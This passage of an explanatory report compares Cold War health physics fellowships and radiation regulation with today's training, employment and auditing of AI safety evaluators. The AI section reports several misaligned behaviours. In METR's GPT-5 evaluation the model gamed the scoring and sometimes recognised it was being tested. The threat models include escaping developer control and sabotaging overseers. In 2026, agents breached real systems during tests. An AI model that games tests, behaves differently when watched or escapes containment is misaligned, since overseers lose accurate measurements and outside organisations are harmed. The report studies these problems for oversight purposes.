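| One to three times the working level | 1 | 6 |
| Three to ten times | 7 | 0 |
| More than ten times | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 14 |

The other three mines had run out of ore. The commission concluded that most operators could control radon without prohibitive cost, but its leased mines produced only about 1.3% of the country's uranium.

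State governments were responsible for the other 700 or so mines. In Colorado, the health department's head of occupational health, Paul Jacoe, said in 1960 that more than half the mines exceeded the working level and that ventilation could fix most of them. The state's bureau of mines enforced the rules, and its deputy commissioner, G. A. Franz, said, "Our business is to keep the mines open." Franz began to enforce the limit that December, after tests found suspected cancer cells in a growing share of miners. By 1963 lung cancer had killed 11 of the 768 men in the Service's study who had worked underground for more than five years, about ten times the expected number. This excess was far too large to be chance, unlike the one in the earlier example of 50 deaths.

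Mazuzan and Walker blame the states most and think the federal agencies did better within their legal powers. The two historians worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the commission's regulatory duties, though they say it did not restrict their conclusions. Their legal argument is plausible, because Congress had given the commission authority only over uranium already removed from the ground.

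However, the commission could have asked Congress for the power to protect miners, and a regulator with no production programme might have been more willing to do so. A uranium shortage cannot explain the later delay, since by 1957 the commission was trying to limit its purchases. Mazuzan and Walker suggest that the commission may have wanted to avoid a fight with the states and more work for its busy staff.

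### Iodine in milk

The commission's experts were not always open with the public about fallout from weapons tests. Charles Dunham directed its Division of Biology and Medicine, which had overseen the fellowships in their early years. In February 1961 he told President Kennedy that if the tests had continued at the 1958 rate, "civilized man would have been in trouble". Dunham could evidently judge the commission's work, but neither he nor any other commission spokesman had ever said this in public.

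In July 1962, three small bomb tests in Nevada raised iodine-131 in some local milk to many times the federal guideline. Utah's health officials arranged for dairies to feed the cows stored hay and to turn the milk into cheese and butter, which gave the iodine time to decay. The Public Health Service praised the officials and argued that the guideline should apply to fallout. The commission said the guideline covered only peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Federal Radiation Council largely agreed with the commission, and its chairman called the states' precautions "premature".

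The Service was more willing than the commission to support precautions, but it was not a consistent critic. Like the commission, it had repeatedly assured the public that fallout was not a major health hazard.

### Training the other regulators

Under a 1959 law, the commission could train state employees for free and hand over some of its regulatory duties to states with adequate programmes. The states lacked expertise, and Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, had worried that they would start regulating "before they know an isotope from a cow". The commission also wanted to keep control. Price had argued for legislation that would put "a fence around" the states, and the law required state standards to be compatible with the commission's.

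By May 1963 six states had signed agreements. Their inspectors took over inspecting most users of radioactive isotopes, such as hospitals and factories, while the commission kept control of reactors. Free training therefore produced more inspectors but gave them no authority over the commission's most hazardous work.

Many states also wanted atomic industry as much as the commission did. In Kentucky, the first to sign, the number of licensees rose from 85 to 165 in just over two years, and a former state official boasted that users unanimously praised the faster service. Michigan refused to sign. Its health commissioner, Albert Heustis, said that only the state's own monitoring around a reactor site near Monroe had given it reliable background data. Michigan could check the commission's assurances against those measurements, regardless of who had trained the people who took them.

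The Public Health Service paid to train a separate supply of specialists. By early 1962 its support had given "a great impetus" to their training, according to the congressional hearing record *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*. The programme was still running in some form in 1970, when the Service published *University curriculums and fellowships in radiological health*, so it overlapped with the commission's fellowships for at least eight years. In 1962 the Service's advisers called for a sixfold increase in its radiation budget over seven years, partly so that it could work more closely with state and local health laboratories. Specialists trained with the Service's support could therefore expect more jobs outside the atomic programme.

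The second sponsor added experts, including about 50 of the candidates for certification in Moeller's study, but their training may not have made them more independent. They took the same examination as the commission's fellows and probably learned much the same methods. The Service had also begun its mine study in 1950, probably long before it paid for many university places, so its own trainees cannot be the main reason it was willing to report bad news. Its staff had more freedom because their employer neither made weapons nor bought uranium.

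Even that freedom had limits. Bruce Maxwell, of the Service's radiological health laboratory, warned in an internal memorandum that both agencies had failed the miners and were using their lack of legal authority as an excuse. If large numbers of miners died, he wrote, the Service would have to admit that "we did too little too late". His superiors decided to leave enforcement to the states.

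## What happened to the supply of health physicists after the fellowships ended?

American universities awarded more than 400 health physics degrees in 1975, two years after the fellowships ended, and 79 in 2022. Most of the decline came in the late 1990s and after 2013.

The commission decided in 1972 to end all its special fellowships, and they stopped on 30 June 1973, the end of the fiscal year. ORAU's history gives no reason for the decision and records no reaction from the universities or the Health Physics Society.

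The most likely explanation is that the federal government was cutting its support for graduate students in general. In April 1971 Physics Today reported that the National Science Foundation was cutting its graduate fellowships and traineeships from $28.3 million to $20.0 million in one year. The Foundation said the supply of people with advanced degrees already matched demand, and that it expected surpluses "in some areas". Its director, Guyford Stever, told Physics Today in 1972 that physics had suffered badly from the drop in atomic energy and defence research. By the following spring the commission's laboratories had announced layoffs, including 500 at Oak Ridge, according to Physics Today's *Budget*.

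The health physics fellowships cost too little for saving money to be much of a reason to end them. They had averaged about $260,000 a year, while the commission's physical research programme cost $241 million in 1973 and the commission was asking for $250 million for 1974. Health physicists did not seem to be in surplus either, since the commission was adding staff to license more reactors. But the commission ended the larger nuclear engineering fellowships at the same time, so it may never have considered health physics separately. It could also have decided that the health physics fellowships had served their purpose, as it had decided about the advanced fellowships in 1967.

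### Smaller schemes

The Health Physics Society's *Human Capital Crisis Task Force Report* (2004) gives counts of the federal fellowships in the field. The averages come from dividing its figures.

| Period | Federal health physics fellowships | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–73 | about 900 | 38 |
| 1974–88 | 0 | 0 |
| 1989–99 | 171 | 16 |
| 2001 | 4 | 4 |

The figure of zero is slightly too low, because ORAU lists a Nuclear Engineering and Health Physics Fellowship among the Department of Energy's programmes of 1976–89. However, most of the money went to engineers. In 1985 ORAU surveyed 32 people who had held either this fellowship or one in fusion technology. Of the 28 who replied, only eight or nine (about 30%) had degrees in health physics or related biology.

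The Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's laboratories, started the Applied Health Physics Fellowship in fiscal year 1989. The department paid for master's students and, like the commission, sent them to its own sites for practical work, which 150 of the 171 fellows did. More than one in three of the 449 applicants succeeded, compared with about one in five in 1950.

About a quarter of these fellows never told the administrators what they did next. Of the rest, 41% took jobs with the department or its contractors, 12% went on to a PhD and 6% joined federal or state agencies. These figures are grouped by employer, so they cannot be compared with the 82% retention that the commission's programme reported in 1971. For example, a fellow who became a hospital health physicist would be lost to the department while still working in the profession.

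The Health Physics Society also used its general funds to award 103 fellowships between 1985 and 2003. It traced 75 of the 102 recipients and found 72 of them working in radiation protection or a related field. Even if everyone it could not trace had left the field, 71% of recipients would have stayed.

These schemes were much smaller than the commission's, but a full replacement would not have been expensive. The heads of health physics programmes estimated in 2003 that a graduate student cost about $30,000 a year, including tuition and a stipend. The commission had supported an average of about 60 students at a time, so supporting the same number would have cost about $1.8 million a year.

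Thomas Johnson, a professor at Colorado State University, told Physics Today that by 2023 the department had no money for training health physicists, and that most of his students wanted to work there or already did (*Alarm sounded over declining US radiation professional workforce*, 2023). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was paying for some health physics education.

### The degree counts

The best record of supply is a survey by the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE), which ORAU manages for the Department of Energy. ORISE and its predecessors have surveyed universities since 1972 and collected degree figures back to 1966. *Health Physics Enrollments & Degrees Survey Data* (2017) reports just over 125 degrees from 29 programmes in 1966. The total peaked in 1975, when 58 programmes had nearly 1,200 students. Bachelor's degrees peaked at nearly 165 in 1978. Women's share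 of degrees rose from 6% in 1973 to almost 32% in 1986.

The table shows selected later years.

| Year | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 84 | 206 | 39 | 329 |
| 2000 | 33 | 79 | 24 | 136 |
| 2007 | 79 | 91 | 28 | 198 |
| 2013 | 88 | 86 | 14 | 188 |
| 2018 | 39 | 64 | 19 | 122 |
| 2021 | 19 | 71 | 10 | 100 |
| 2022 | 21 | 52 | 6 | 79 |

In 1996 the number of master's degrees rose by two, but enrolment in master's courses fell from 569 to 460. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Health Physics Enrollments Decreased at all Levels in 1996* (1997) reported that master's enrolment had been falling since 1993. The number of degrees fell a few years later, as the smaller classes graduated.

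ORISE has revised the series, so small differences between editions mean little. ORISE's *Health Physics Enrollments and Degrees Brief* (2001) gave 88 master's degrees and 35 doctorates for 2000, but the table uses lower figures from ORISE's *Health Physics Enrollments and Degrees Survey, 2008 Data* (2009). The original count of undergraduates in 2000 was 167, while the 50-year series has about 70. Thomas Edison State College in New Jersey had 95 undergraduates that year, so ORISE probably removed it from the later count. The college had awarded only eight degrees, so enrolment can be a poor predictor of the number of graduates.

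The newest edition, ORISE's *Health Physics Enrollments and Degrees Survey, 2021–2022 Data* (2023), gives the lowest bachelor's counts in decades, but its comparison with 1973 must be wrong. ORISE wrote that numbers were last this low in 1973, when universities awarded 61 bachelor's degrees. Sixty-one is about three times the 2022 figure, and ORISE's own table shows only 33 for 2000.

The fall in master's degrees between 2021 and 2022 came entirely from one university. Oregon State awarded 40 in 2021 and 19 in 2022, while all other universities combined went from 31 to 33. With so few graduates, a change at one large programme can look like a national trend.

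Six universities told ORISE that they had closed or were closing their programmes. One was the University of Tennessee, which had taken the commission's fellows. Of the 18 universities that took fellows in 1971–72, only Purdue reported any health physics degrees for 2021 or 2022. Some of the others may still teach the subject within nuclear engineering, where ORISE would not necessarily include it in these figures.

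### Did the students follow the money or the jobs?

The Health Physics Society's task force blamed the shortage of graduates mainly on a lack of funding. The task force was also asking for more funding, and demand for health physicists changed over the same years. The next table puts the two side by side.

| Years | Federal fellowships | Demand | Students and degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | Almost none | Reactor building, until new orders stopped after 1978 | Degrees peak in 1975, bachelor's degrees in 1978 |
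| 1979–88 | Almost none | No new reactor orders | Enrolment steady at first, below 1,000 by 1987 |
| 1989–93 | About 16 a year | Clean-up of nuclear weapons sites | Graduate enrolment peaks at about 925 in 1993 |
| 1994–2000 | About 16 a year until 1999 | Nuclear employment falling by 1995 | Total enrolment falls from about 1,100 to under 400 |
| 2001–07 | Four in 2001 | Retirements and work on nuclear terrorism | Degrees rise from 131 to 198 |
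| 2008–22 | No comparable count | Cheap gas, reactor closures, hospital jobs | Degrees fall from 189 to 79 |

The years after 1973 are the strongest evidence against the society's explanation. At their average rate, the commission's fellows would have made up only about a tenth of the graduates of 1975. Some of that year's graduates had begun their studies while the fellowships were still running, but total enrolment held up into the early 1980s, when nearly all the fellows must have left. Other students had replaced them, or other funding had replaced the fellowships. The Public Health Service may have provided some of that funding, since its own training programme was still running in 1970.

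Jobs outside the atomic sites probably helped. In 1975, 89 new graduates planned to work at medical facilities, compared with 29 at government sites run by contractors. By the time the fellowships ended, students could choose health physics without expecting to work for the commission or its contractors.

Doctorates in health physics seem more dependent on federal money. They fell from 76 in 1975 to 39 in the mid-1990s and five in 2011, then rose to 18 in 2015. A doctoral student needs several years of support, and the commission had offered up to three. But American universities also awarded fewer physics doctorates overall during the 1970s, so the end of the fellowships may not have been the main cause of the decline.

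The effects of fellowship money and job openings in 1989 cannot be separated, because the Department of Energy began a large clean-up of its weapons sites that year and started the new fellowship partly to supply its own workforce. A student who enrolled in 1990 might have wanted the stipend, a clean-up job or both.

The 1990s are easier to interpret. Master's enrolment fell by 323 students between 1995 and 2000, and 280 of that fall came by 1999, while the department was still running its fellowship. If each fellow studied for two years, the department was supporting only about 31 at a time, so losing all of them would have explained less than a tenth of the fall. The department may have cut new awards before 1999, but that would still explain little of the fall. ORISE cites a department brief that reported a decline in nuclear-related employment in 1995, which is consistent with enrolment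 falling because there were fewer jobs.

Losing the fellowships could have done more damage than these numbers show. The society's task force said the department's awards gave universities and their teachers stable support, and a small university department might close if it lost even two or three students. Between 1995 and 2002 the number of programmes producing at least five graduates a year fell from 20 to seven. But many of these programmes were shrinking before the funding ended.

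Emily Caffrey, who directs the health physics programme at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, blames the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. She told Physics Today that students had concluded "nuclear stuff is just going to go away." Her explanation fits the fall in bachelor's degrees after 1978, though the last reactor order came before the accident. It cannot explain why graduate enrolment reached its record 14 years later.

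Reactors also have a limited effect on the demand for graduates. Power plants employed more than half of the radiation protection staff the society counted in 2004, but only about 12% of their permanent posts required a four-year degree, and most of the rest were technician jobs.

The recovery after 2001 suggests that students can return without a large fellowship programme. There were four federal fellowships in 2001, and degrees rose by half over the next six years. However, the society's count of fellowships ends in 2001, and the degree series does not show how students paid for their courses, so new federal money could have contributed.

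Fellowships probably mattered most for doctorates and for keeping small departments open, while the availability of jobs accounts for more of the change in bachelor's and master's degrees. The two effects are hard to separate because many of the jobs also depended on federal money. For example, when the government paid contractors to clean up Hanford, it created jobs for health physicists whether or not it funded their degrees.

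### Is there a shortage now?

Health physicists have been warning of a shortage since at least 2001. The society's task force estimated that 167 people would retire each year, based on 6,700 practitioners with 40-year careers, while universities were producing only 122 graduates.

This comparison assumes that every retiree needs a replacement with a health physics degree. About 3,750 of the 6,700 worked at power plants. If 88% of those plant workers were in posts that did not require a degree, excluding them leaves about 3,400 of the 6,700, of whom only 85 would retire each year. By that measure there were enough graduates. However, some graduates would have gone into other work, and the workforce was probably older than the task force assumed when it spread ages evenly. The task force thought that the most critical near-term need at power plants was for technicians.

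In June 2003 a House subcommittee heard that demand for health physicists in nuclear energy would exceed supply by 210% over the next decade. The power plants seem to have kept up their staffing anyway. A 2022 review cites a figure from their trade group of 3,700 to 3,800 radiation protection staff, almost the same as the society's count in 2004, though the group may have been reusing old figures.

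The evidence of a shortage is better now. Johnson's job board lists about 80 openings a month, and employers ask for a degree in about three-quarters of them. He says many stay open for months. No graduate in ORISE's latest survey was still looking for work. Charles Ferguson of the National Academies had also heard of radiation professionals trained at Hanford leaving for unrelated jobs at Amazon and Microsoft.

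More jobs have not been enough to fill the courses. Caffrey thinks the main problem is that students have never heard of the profession, and some of the commission's former fellows said this had been true of them too. Johnson's department had 15 graduate students in 2023 and turned away two or three more because it could not fund them. A few fellowships would have made a noticeable difference there, but they would do less for the bachelor's programmes, whose students are usually not on fellowships.

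Warnings continued in 2026. *Nuclear is booming. The workforce isn't ready* (Potter, 2026) described concern at a University of Utah symposium that the country might lack radiation safety workers for new reactors. *Amid 'nuclear renaissance,' Idaho worries about job demands* (East Idaho News, 2026) reported that Wendi Secrist, an Idaho workforce official, cited a 2025 study for the Department of Energy at the same meeting and said the nuclear industry would need another 184,000 people to reach the department's goal of 400 gigawatts by 2050. That figure covers every kind of nuclear job, and the goal is very ambitious.

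In AAHP's *The Nuclear Industry Is Hiring. Here's Why Certified Health Physicists Are Ready* (August 2026), a radiation protection manager at the reactor company Westinghouse describes growth throughout the fuel supply chain, from uranium mining onwards. AAHP, the professional academy for certified health physicists, has an interest in promoting its members, but companies that make radioactive cancer drugs also want more trained people. In BioSpace's *Facing Talent Crunch, Radiopharma Field Casts a Wide Net*, Frank Scholz, who runs one of these companies, named health physics among the subjects that universities need to expand.

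None of these warnings includes a current count of vacancies for health physicists. At the end of 2025, ORISE still listed the 2021–22 survey as its latest, so it is unclear whether the new demand has brought students back.

State radiation programmes may have the most trouble hiring. Johnson said in 2023 that someone with a master's degree could earn more than $100,000 at a federal site but less than $50,000 at some state agencies. Some states were hiring graduates in biology or other sciences and sending them on training courses, much as Du Pont had done with its pharmacist.

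## Who evaluates AI systems for safety today, and how are they trained?

Most AI safety evaluators work for a few government institutes, non-profits and testing firms, or for the companies whose systems they test. They usually come from machine learning, software or computer security and learn to evaluate on the job. The work has no standard degree or examination, but Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire independent auditors starting in 2028.

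### One evaluation, step by step

In August 2025 METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Later models are more capable than GPT-5, but METR described its methods in unusual detail, and evaluators still follow much the same steps.

To evaluate GPT-5, METR first chose three threats: the model could greatly speed up AI research, survive outside its developer's control, or sabotage the people overseeing it. A model would need to complete long technical tasks without help to do any of these, so METR measured how long a task GPT-5 could complete.

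The tasks were mostly software problems that would take a skilled person from a few seconds to many hours. METR had paid people to attempt many of them, so it knew roughly how long each one took.

Evaluators then try to get the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They give it tools to run commands, read the results and correct its mistakes. If a tool is broken, a dangerous model can look harmless. The number of attempts matters too. Suppose that a model breaks into a test computer in 30% of its attempts, and that each attempt is independent. Its chance of at least one success in five is:

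1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The 83% figure matters to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and the 30% figure matters to a company that wants a reliable assistant.

METR summarised its scores as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A simplified version of the curve it fits is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + task length ÷ time horizon)

GPT-5's time horizon was about 137 minutes, though it could plausibly have been between about one and four and a half hours. On this curve, it would complete 90% of 15-minute tasks but only 22% of eight-hour ones. GPT-5 also passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. METR counted these as failures after its staff reviewed the model's work.

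METR judged that GPT-5 fell well short of what the three threats would require. That judgment called for caution because the model sometimes reasoned that it was being tested, and METR had to rely on OpenAI's word for some facts about the model's training. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

Few people have all the skills that this work takes:

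| Step | Skill | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threat | Knowledge of a field such as hacking or virology | Measure something no attacker needs |
| Building tasks | Software engineering | Let the model pass by a shortcut |
| Eliciting performance | Experience with AI models | Make a dangerous model look weak |
| Containing the model | Computer security | Let the model reach outside systems |
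| Scoring | Statistics | Mistake luck for ability |
| Judging the result | Caution, and willingness to disappoint the developer | Turn a narrow result into a general assurance |

Containment failed in several tests in 2026, and models reached the systems of real organisations, in some cases because the testers had configured the tests wrongly. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the breach led to a wave of similar admissions, and that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

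These failures suggest that even well-funded organisations lack some of the skills they need to test models safely. Haste could also have contributed, since developers test new models under pressure to release them. The rate of such mistakes is hard to estimate without knowing how many tests went as planned.

### Who employs evaluators?

The main employers differ in where their money comes from and in what they can demand from a developer.

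| Employer | Main work | Source of money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests leading models, mostly by agreement with developers | British government |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models for national security risks and helps to develop standards | US government |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models | EU budget |
| METR | Studies how capable and controllable models are | Mostly donations |
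| Private firms, such as the security company Irregular | Test models under contract | Mostly fees from clients |
| Developers' own teams | Test models during training and before release | The developer |

The UK institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many were lawyers and policy officials, so it must have had far fewer evaluators. METR had a few dozen people. Developers rarely say how many of their staff test for dangerous capabilities, and a researcher may build a safeguard one month and test it the next.

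The number of evaluators depends on who counts as one. A 2024 study for the British government estimated that 524 UK firms sold AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI systems can be trusted, and that they employed about 12,600 people. Most of them probably check for things like bias or data protection, not whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The number of people worldwide who do the kind of work METR did on GPT-5 is probably in the hundreds or low thousands, but this is a guess.

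Governments struggle to match developers' salaries. In 2025 the UK institute advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service, but a leading developer can offer an experienced researcher several times as much.

Federal evaluators in the United States may also soon have to work faster. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks for about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). If a thorough evaluation takes one person 12 months, it would take four people to finish it in 90 days and 12 to finish it in 30.

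### What will Illinois require?

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

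The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. The developer must explain in the framework how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside parties to assess both. The auditor then reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with this part of the law, which does not necessarily involve testing the model.

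The developer therefore sets the thresholds, and the auditor mainly checks whether it has followed them. An auditor could do much of this by reading documents and interviewing staff. The law firm Cooley (2026) argues that AI audits go further than financial or privacy audits, because auditors have to consider judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work. That seems right for the hardest parts of an audit. If a developer promises in its framework that a model will refuse to help with weapons, an auditor needs to know whether the developer's tests of those refusals were any good.

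The requirements for auditors are loose. An auditing firm must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had contracted with a few specialists could arguably qualify. The law specifies no qualifications for the specialists, and it lets developers choose their own auditors.

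It prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer from making payment depend on the results. But the developer still pays the auditor, who will usually want to be hired again next year.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Regulators may see less than the auditor. Cooley says that the developer must give them the audit report, but the Act requires it only to send a redacted copy and to provide access, again with redactions, when they ask.

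A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The developer also has to publish a summary of the audit within 30 days, and bad publicity from the summary may worry it more than the fine.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculated that the 2028 start date gave people roughly a year and a half to build auditing expertise. By December 2026, about 13 months remained.

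### What has California done?

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. The first, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a public registry by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. A covered audit checks the controls, processes or systems a company needs for its AI to comply with state law.

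Registration requires disclosure but no examination. An auditor must list any relevant certifications, though it does not need to hold one, describe its services in up to 500 words, and explain which standards it applies. The people it assigns to an audit must collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills, but the auditor judges this itself, at least at first. The state can later adopt further standards of competence and can remove auditors who break the rules, so registration could become more like a licence.

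To keep audits independent, the law also bars an auditor from reviewing a system that it materially helped to design or operate, and from assigning anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the developer in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one while working on the audit. This change may be important because developers are among the best-paying employers in the field.

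Licensed accountants can instead follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting. The state accountancy board investigates complaints about them, but AI auditors have no comparable board.

The second law, SB 813, deals with expertise more directly. By 1 January 2028 the state must write criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", including whether their staff have enough technical expertise. It must also decide how to suspend or remove organisations that, for example, have conflicts of interest or mislead the state. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls this a first-in-the-nation framework. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that developers can ignore the framework. Their main incentive to take part is that a court can consider an audit as evidence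 if someone sues over harm from an AI system, though the audit does not settle the case.

The deadlines in the AI audit laws don't fall until 2028 or 2029, so auditors will probably use 2027 to prepare. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expected audits to take off sooner, telling MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### What have developers promised?

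On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its text. Each company agreed to monitor its models, to have both an internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to have a board committee oversee all of this.

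The accord is voluntary. It names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the companies are to develop standards together. Executives at auditing firms have noticed the gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar call for rules, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. These executives would gain from rules that their firms already meet, but they may still be right that a developer free to choose its auditor will be tempted by a cheap and easy one.

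| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Audits from 2028 | Registry by 2029 | Criteria by 2028 | September 2026 |
| Must developers hire an auditor? | Yes, if large | No | No | They promised to |
| What must auditors show? | Experience of hiring safety experts | Registration and a skilled team | Expertise, by criteria not yet written | Nothing specified |

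Some developers had already promised more. In September Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, with "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
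- METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help OpenAI's researchers find faults, and will publish what it discovers.

The assessors can see some unreleased models, source code and training data, far more than METR had for GPT-5. But they have less access than employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation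 with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, whose terms are less demanding. Von Arx's complaint about staff access matters most for finding problems that nobody thought to put in the contract, because assessors can answer listed questions from documents, but employees know what else to ask.

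Goodfire's role also shows how hard it can be to separate testing from consulting. If Goodfire helps OpenAI fix a model's training, California's rule against reviewing one's own work might bar it from auditing that fix. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and if it still holds the stake, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic in Illinois.

In early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on slowing the pace of AI development. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, the essay set out what he thinks legislation should include and the steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

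These agreements allow a rough estimate of how many people the new audits will need. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo is assigning a team of six for four months, which comes to 24 months of one person's work. If ten developers fall under the Illinois law and each audit takes as much effort, the total is:

10 × 24 ÷ 12 = 20 people working full time

Apollo is studying one difficult question, while an auditor must check a whole framework but may not need to run any experiments. Even if each audit took three times as much work, 60 people could do all of them. The legal requirement by itself would therefore create only dozens of specialist jobs. Demand could grow much faster if other states or Congress copied Illinois, or if every developer gave several organisations access, as OpenAI has.

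### How do people enter the field?

Many new evaluators enter the field through short research fellowships. One of the largest is MATS, which places fellows with experienced researchers in Berkeley and London. It planned to take about 120 fellows for 12 weeks in the summer of 2026 and pay each a stipend of roughly $15,000. Much of its money has come from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Evaluation is only one of the subjects fellows can study.

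MATS says about 80% of its earlier alumni now work in AI safety or security, which is close to the retention rate the health physics fellowships reported. As with the fellows, many of these alumni might have entered the field anyway.

Developers run fellowships too. Anthropic's lasts about four months and in 2026 paid $3,850 a week, roughly three times the weekly stipend at MATS. Anthropic has said that more than 40% of its first group later joined the company full time. The programme adds researchers to the field, but it adds few independent evaluators when the developer hires the people it trains.

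Other routes are less formal. ARENA, a course in London that lasts about five weeks, teaches programmers to work with AI models and includes a unit on evaluations. The UK institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and outsiders can add tests to a public collection built with it. A programmer can therefore practise parts of the job, and show an employer the results, without a security clearance or access to a secret site. Outsiders cannot easily practise testing an unreleased model, or working out from a developer's internal records whether its safeguards work.

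Government placements more often lead to policy work. The Horizon Fellowship in the United States, for example, places people with technical knowledge in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Universities offer relevant degrees in machine learning, security and statistics, and Britain has funded a doctoral centre in safe and trusted AI since 2019. A doctorate takes three or four years, though, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The tests a student specialises in could easily be obsolete by graduation because every new model passes them.

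### Should evaluators need a certificate?

The British government has made one of the more developed proposals. In September 2025 it published a roadmap for AI assurance that compared three approaches: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms. The government favoured starting with the professionals, and planned to have a group of organisations write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills before there was any certificate. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

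This order makes sense, because an examiner needs to know what competent people can do before deciding who passes. But the roadmap covers every kind of AI assurance, from hiring software to medical devices. A certificate broad enough for all of them might be weak evidence that its holder can safely test a model capable of hacking.

Some certificates already exist. ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, introduced one in AI auditing in 2025 for people who hold certain audit or accounting qualifications. The certificate seems useful for checking a company's controls, which is much of what Illinois will require, but it is unlikely to teach an auditor how to get the best performance out of a dangerous model.

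Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, are expected to use qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models, but they are excused if they search early and still cannot find anyone suitable. Illinois makes no such exception, so a developer there will have to hire an auditor in 2028 whether or not enough good ones exist.

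## Which parts of the fellowship programme would work for AI evaluators?

A government could copy the commission's selection board and follow-up surveys for AI evaluators almost unchanged. It could also set a common syllabus and an examination, but would have to revise both far more often. Field training would be the hardest part to copy, because the commission owned the laboratories where its fellows trained, whereas private companies own the most advanced AI models.

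Writers on AI policy often draw on nuclear history, but rarely for advice on staffing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. These works cover the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The closest they come to discussing training is a call for regulators with deep technical expertise. The lessons about fellowships below are therefore inferences from the historical record, with no established literature to support them.

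Hatz also lists reasons to be careful with the comparison. AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and governments agree less about its risks than they did about the risks of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. But a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can still be instructive if it is clear why it would fail.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) draws a different lesson from nuclear history. Reactor engineers learned from disasters like Chernobyl that adding safety devices to an unsafe design was not enough, and the paper proposes that AI developers build good values into a model from the start of training. If this worked, evaluators would find fewer faults, but someone would still have to check that it had worked, just as safer reactors still need health physicists.

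### Radiation had a unit

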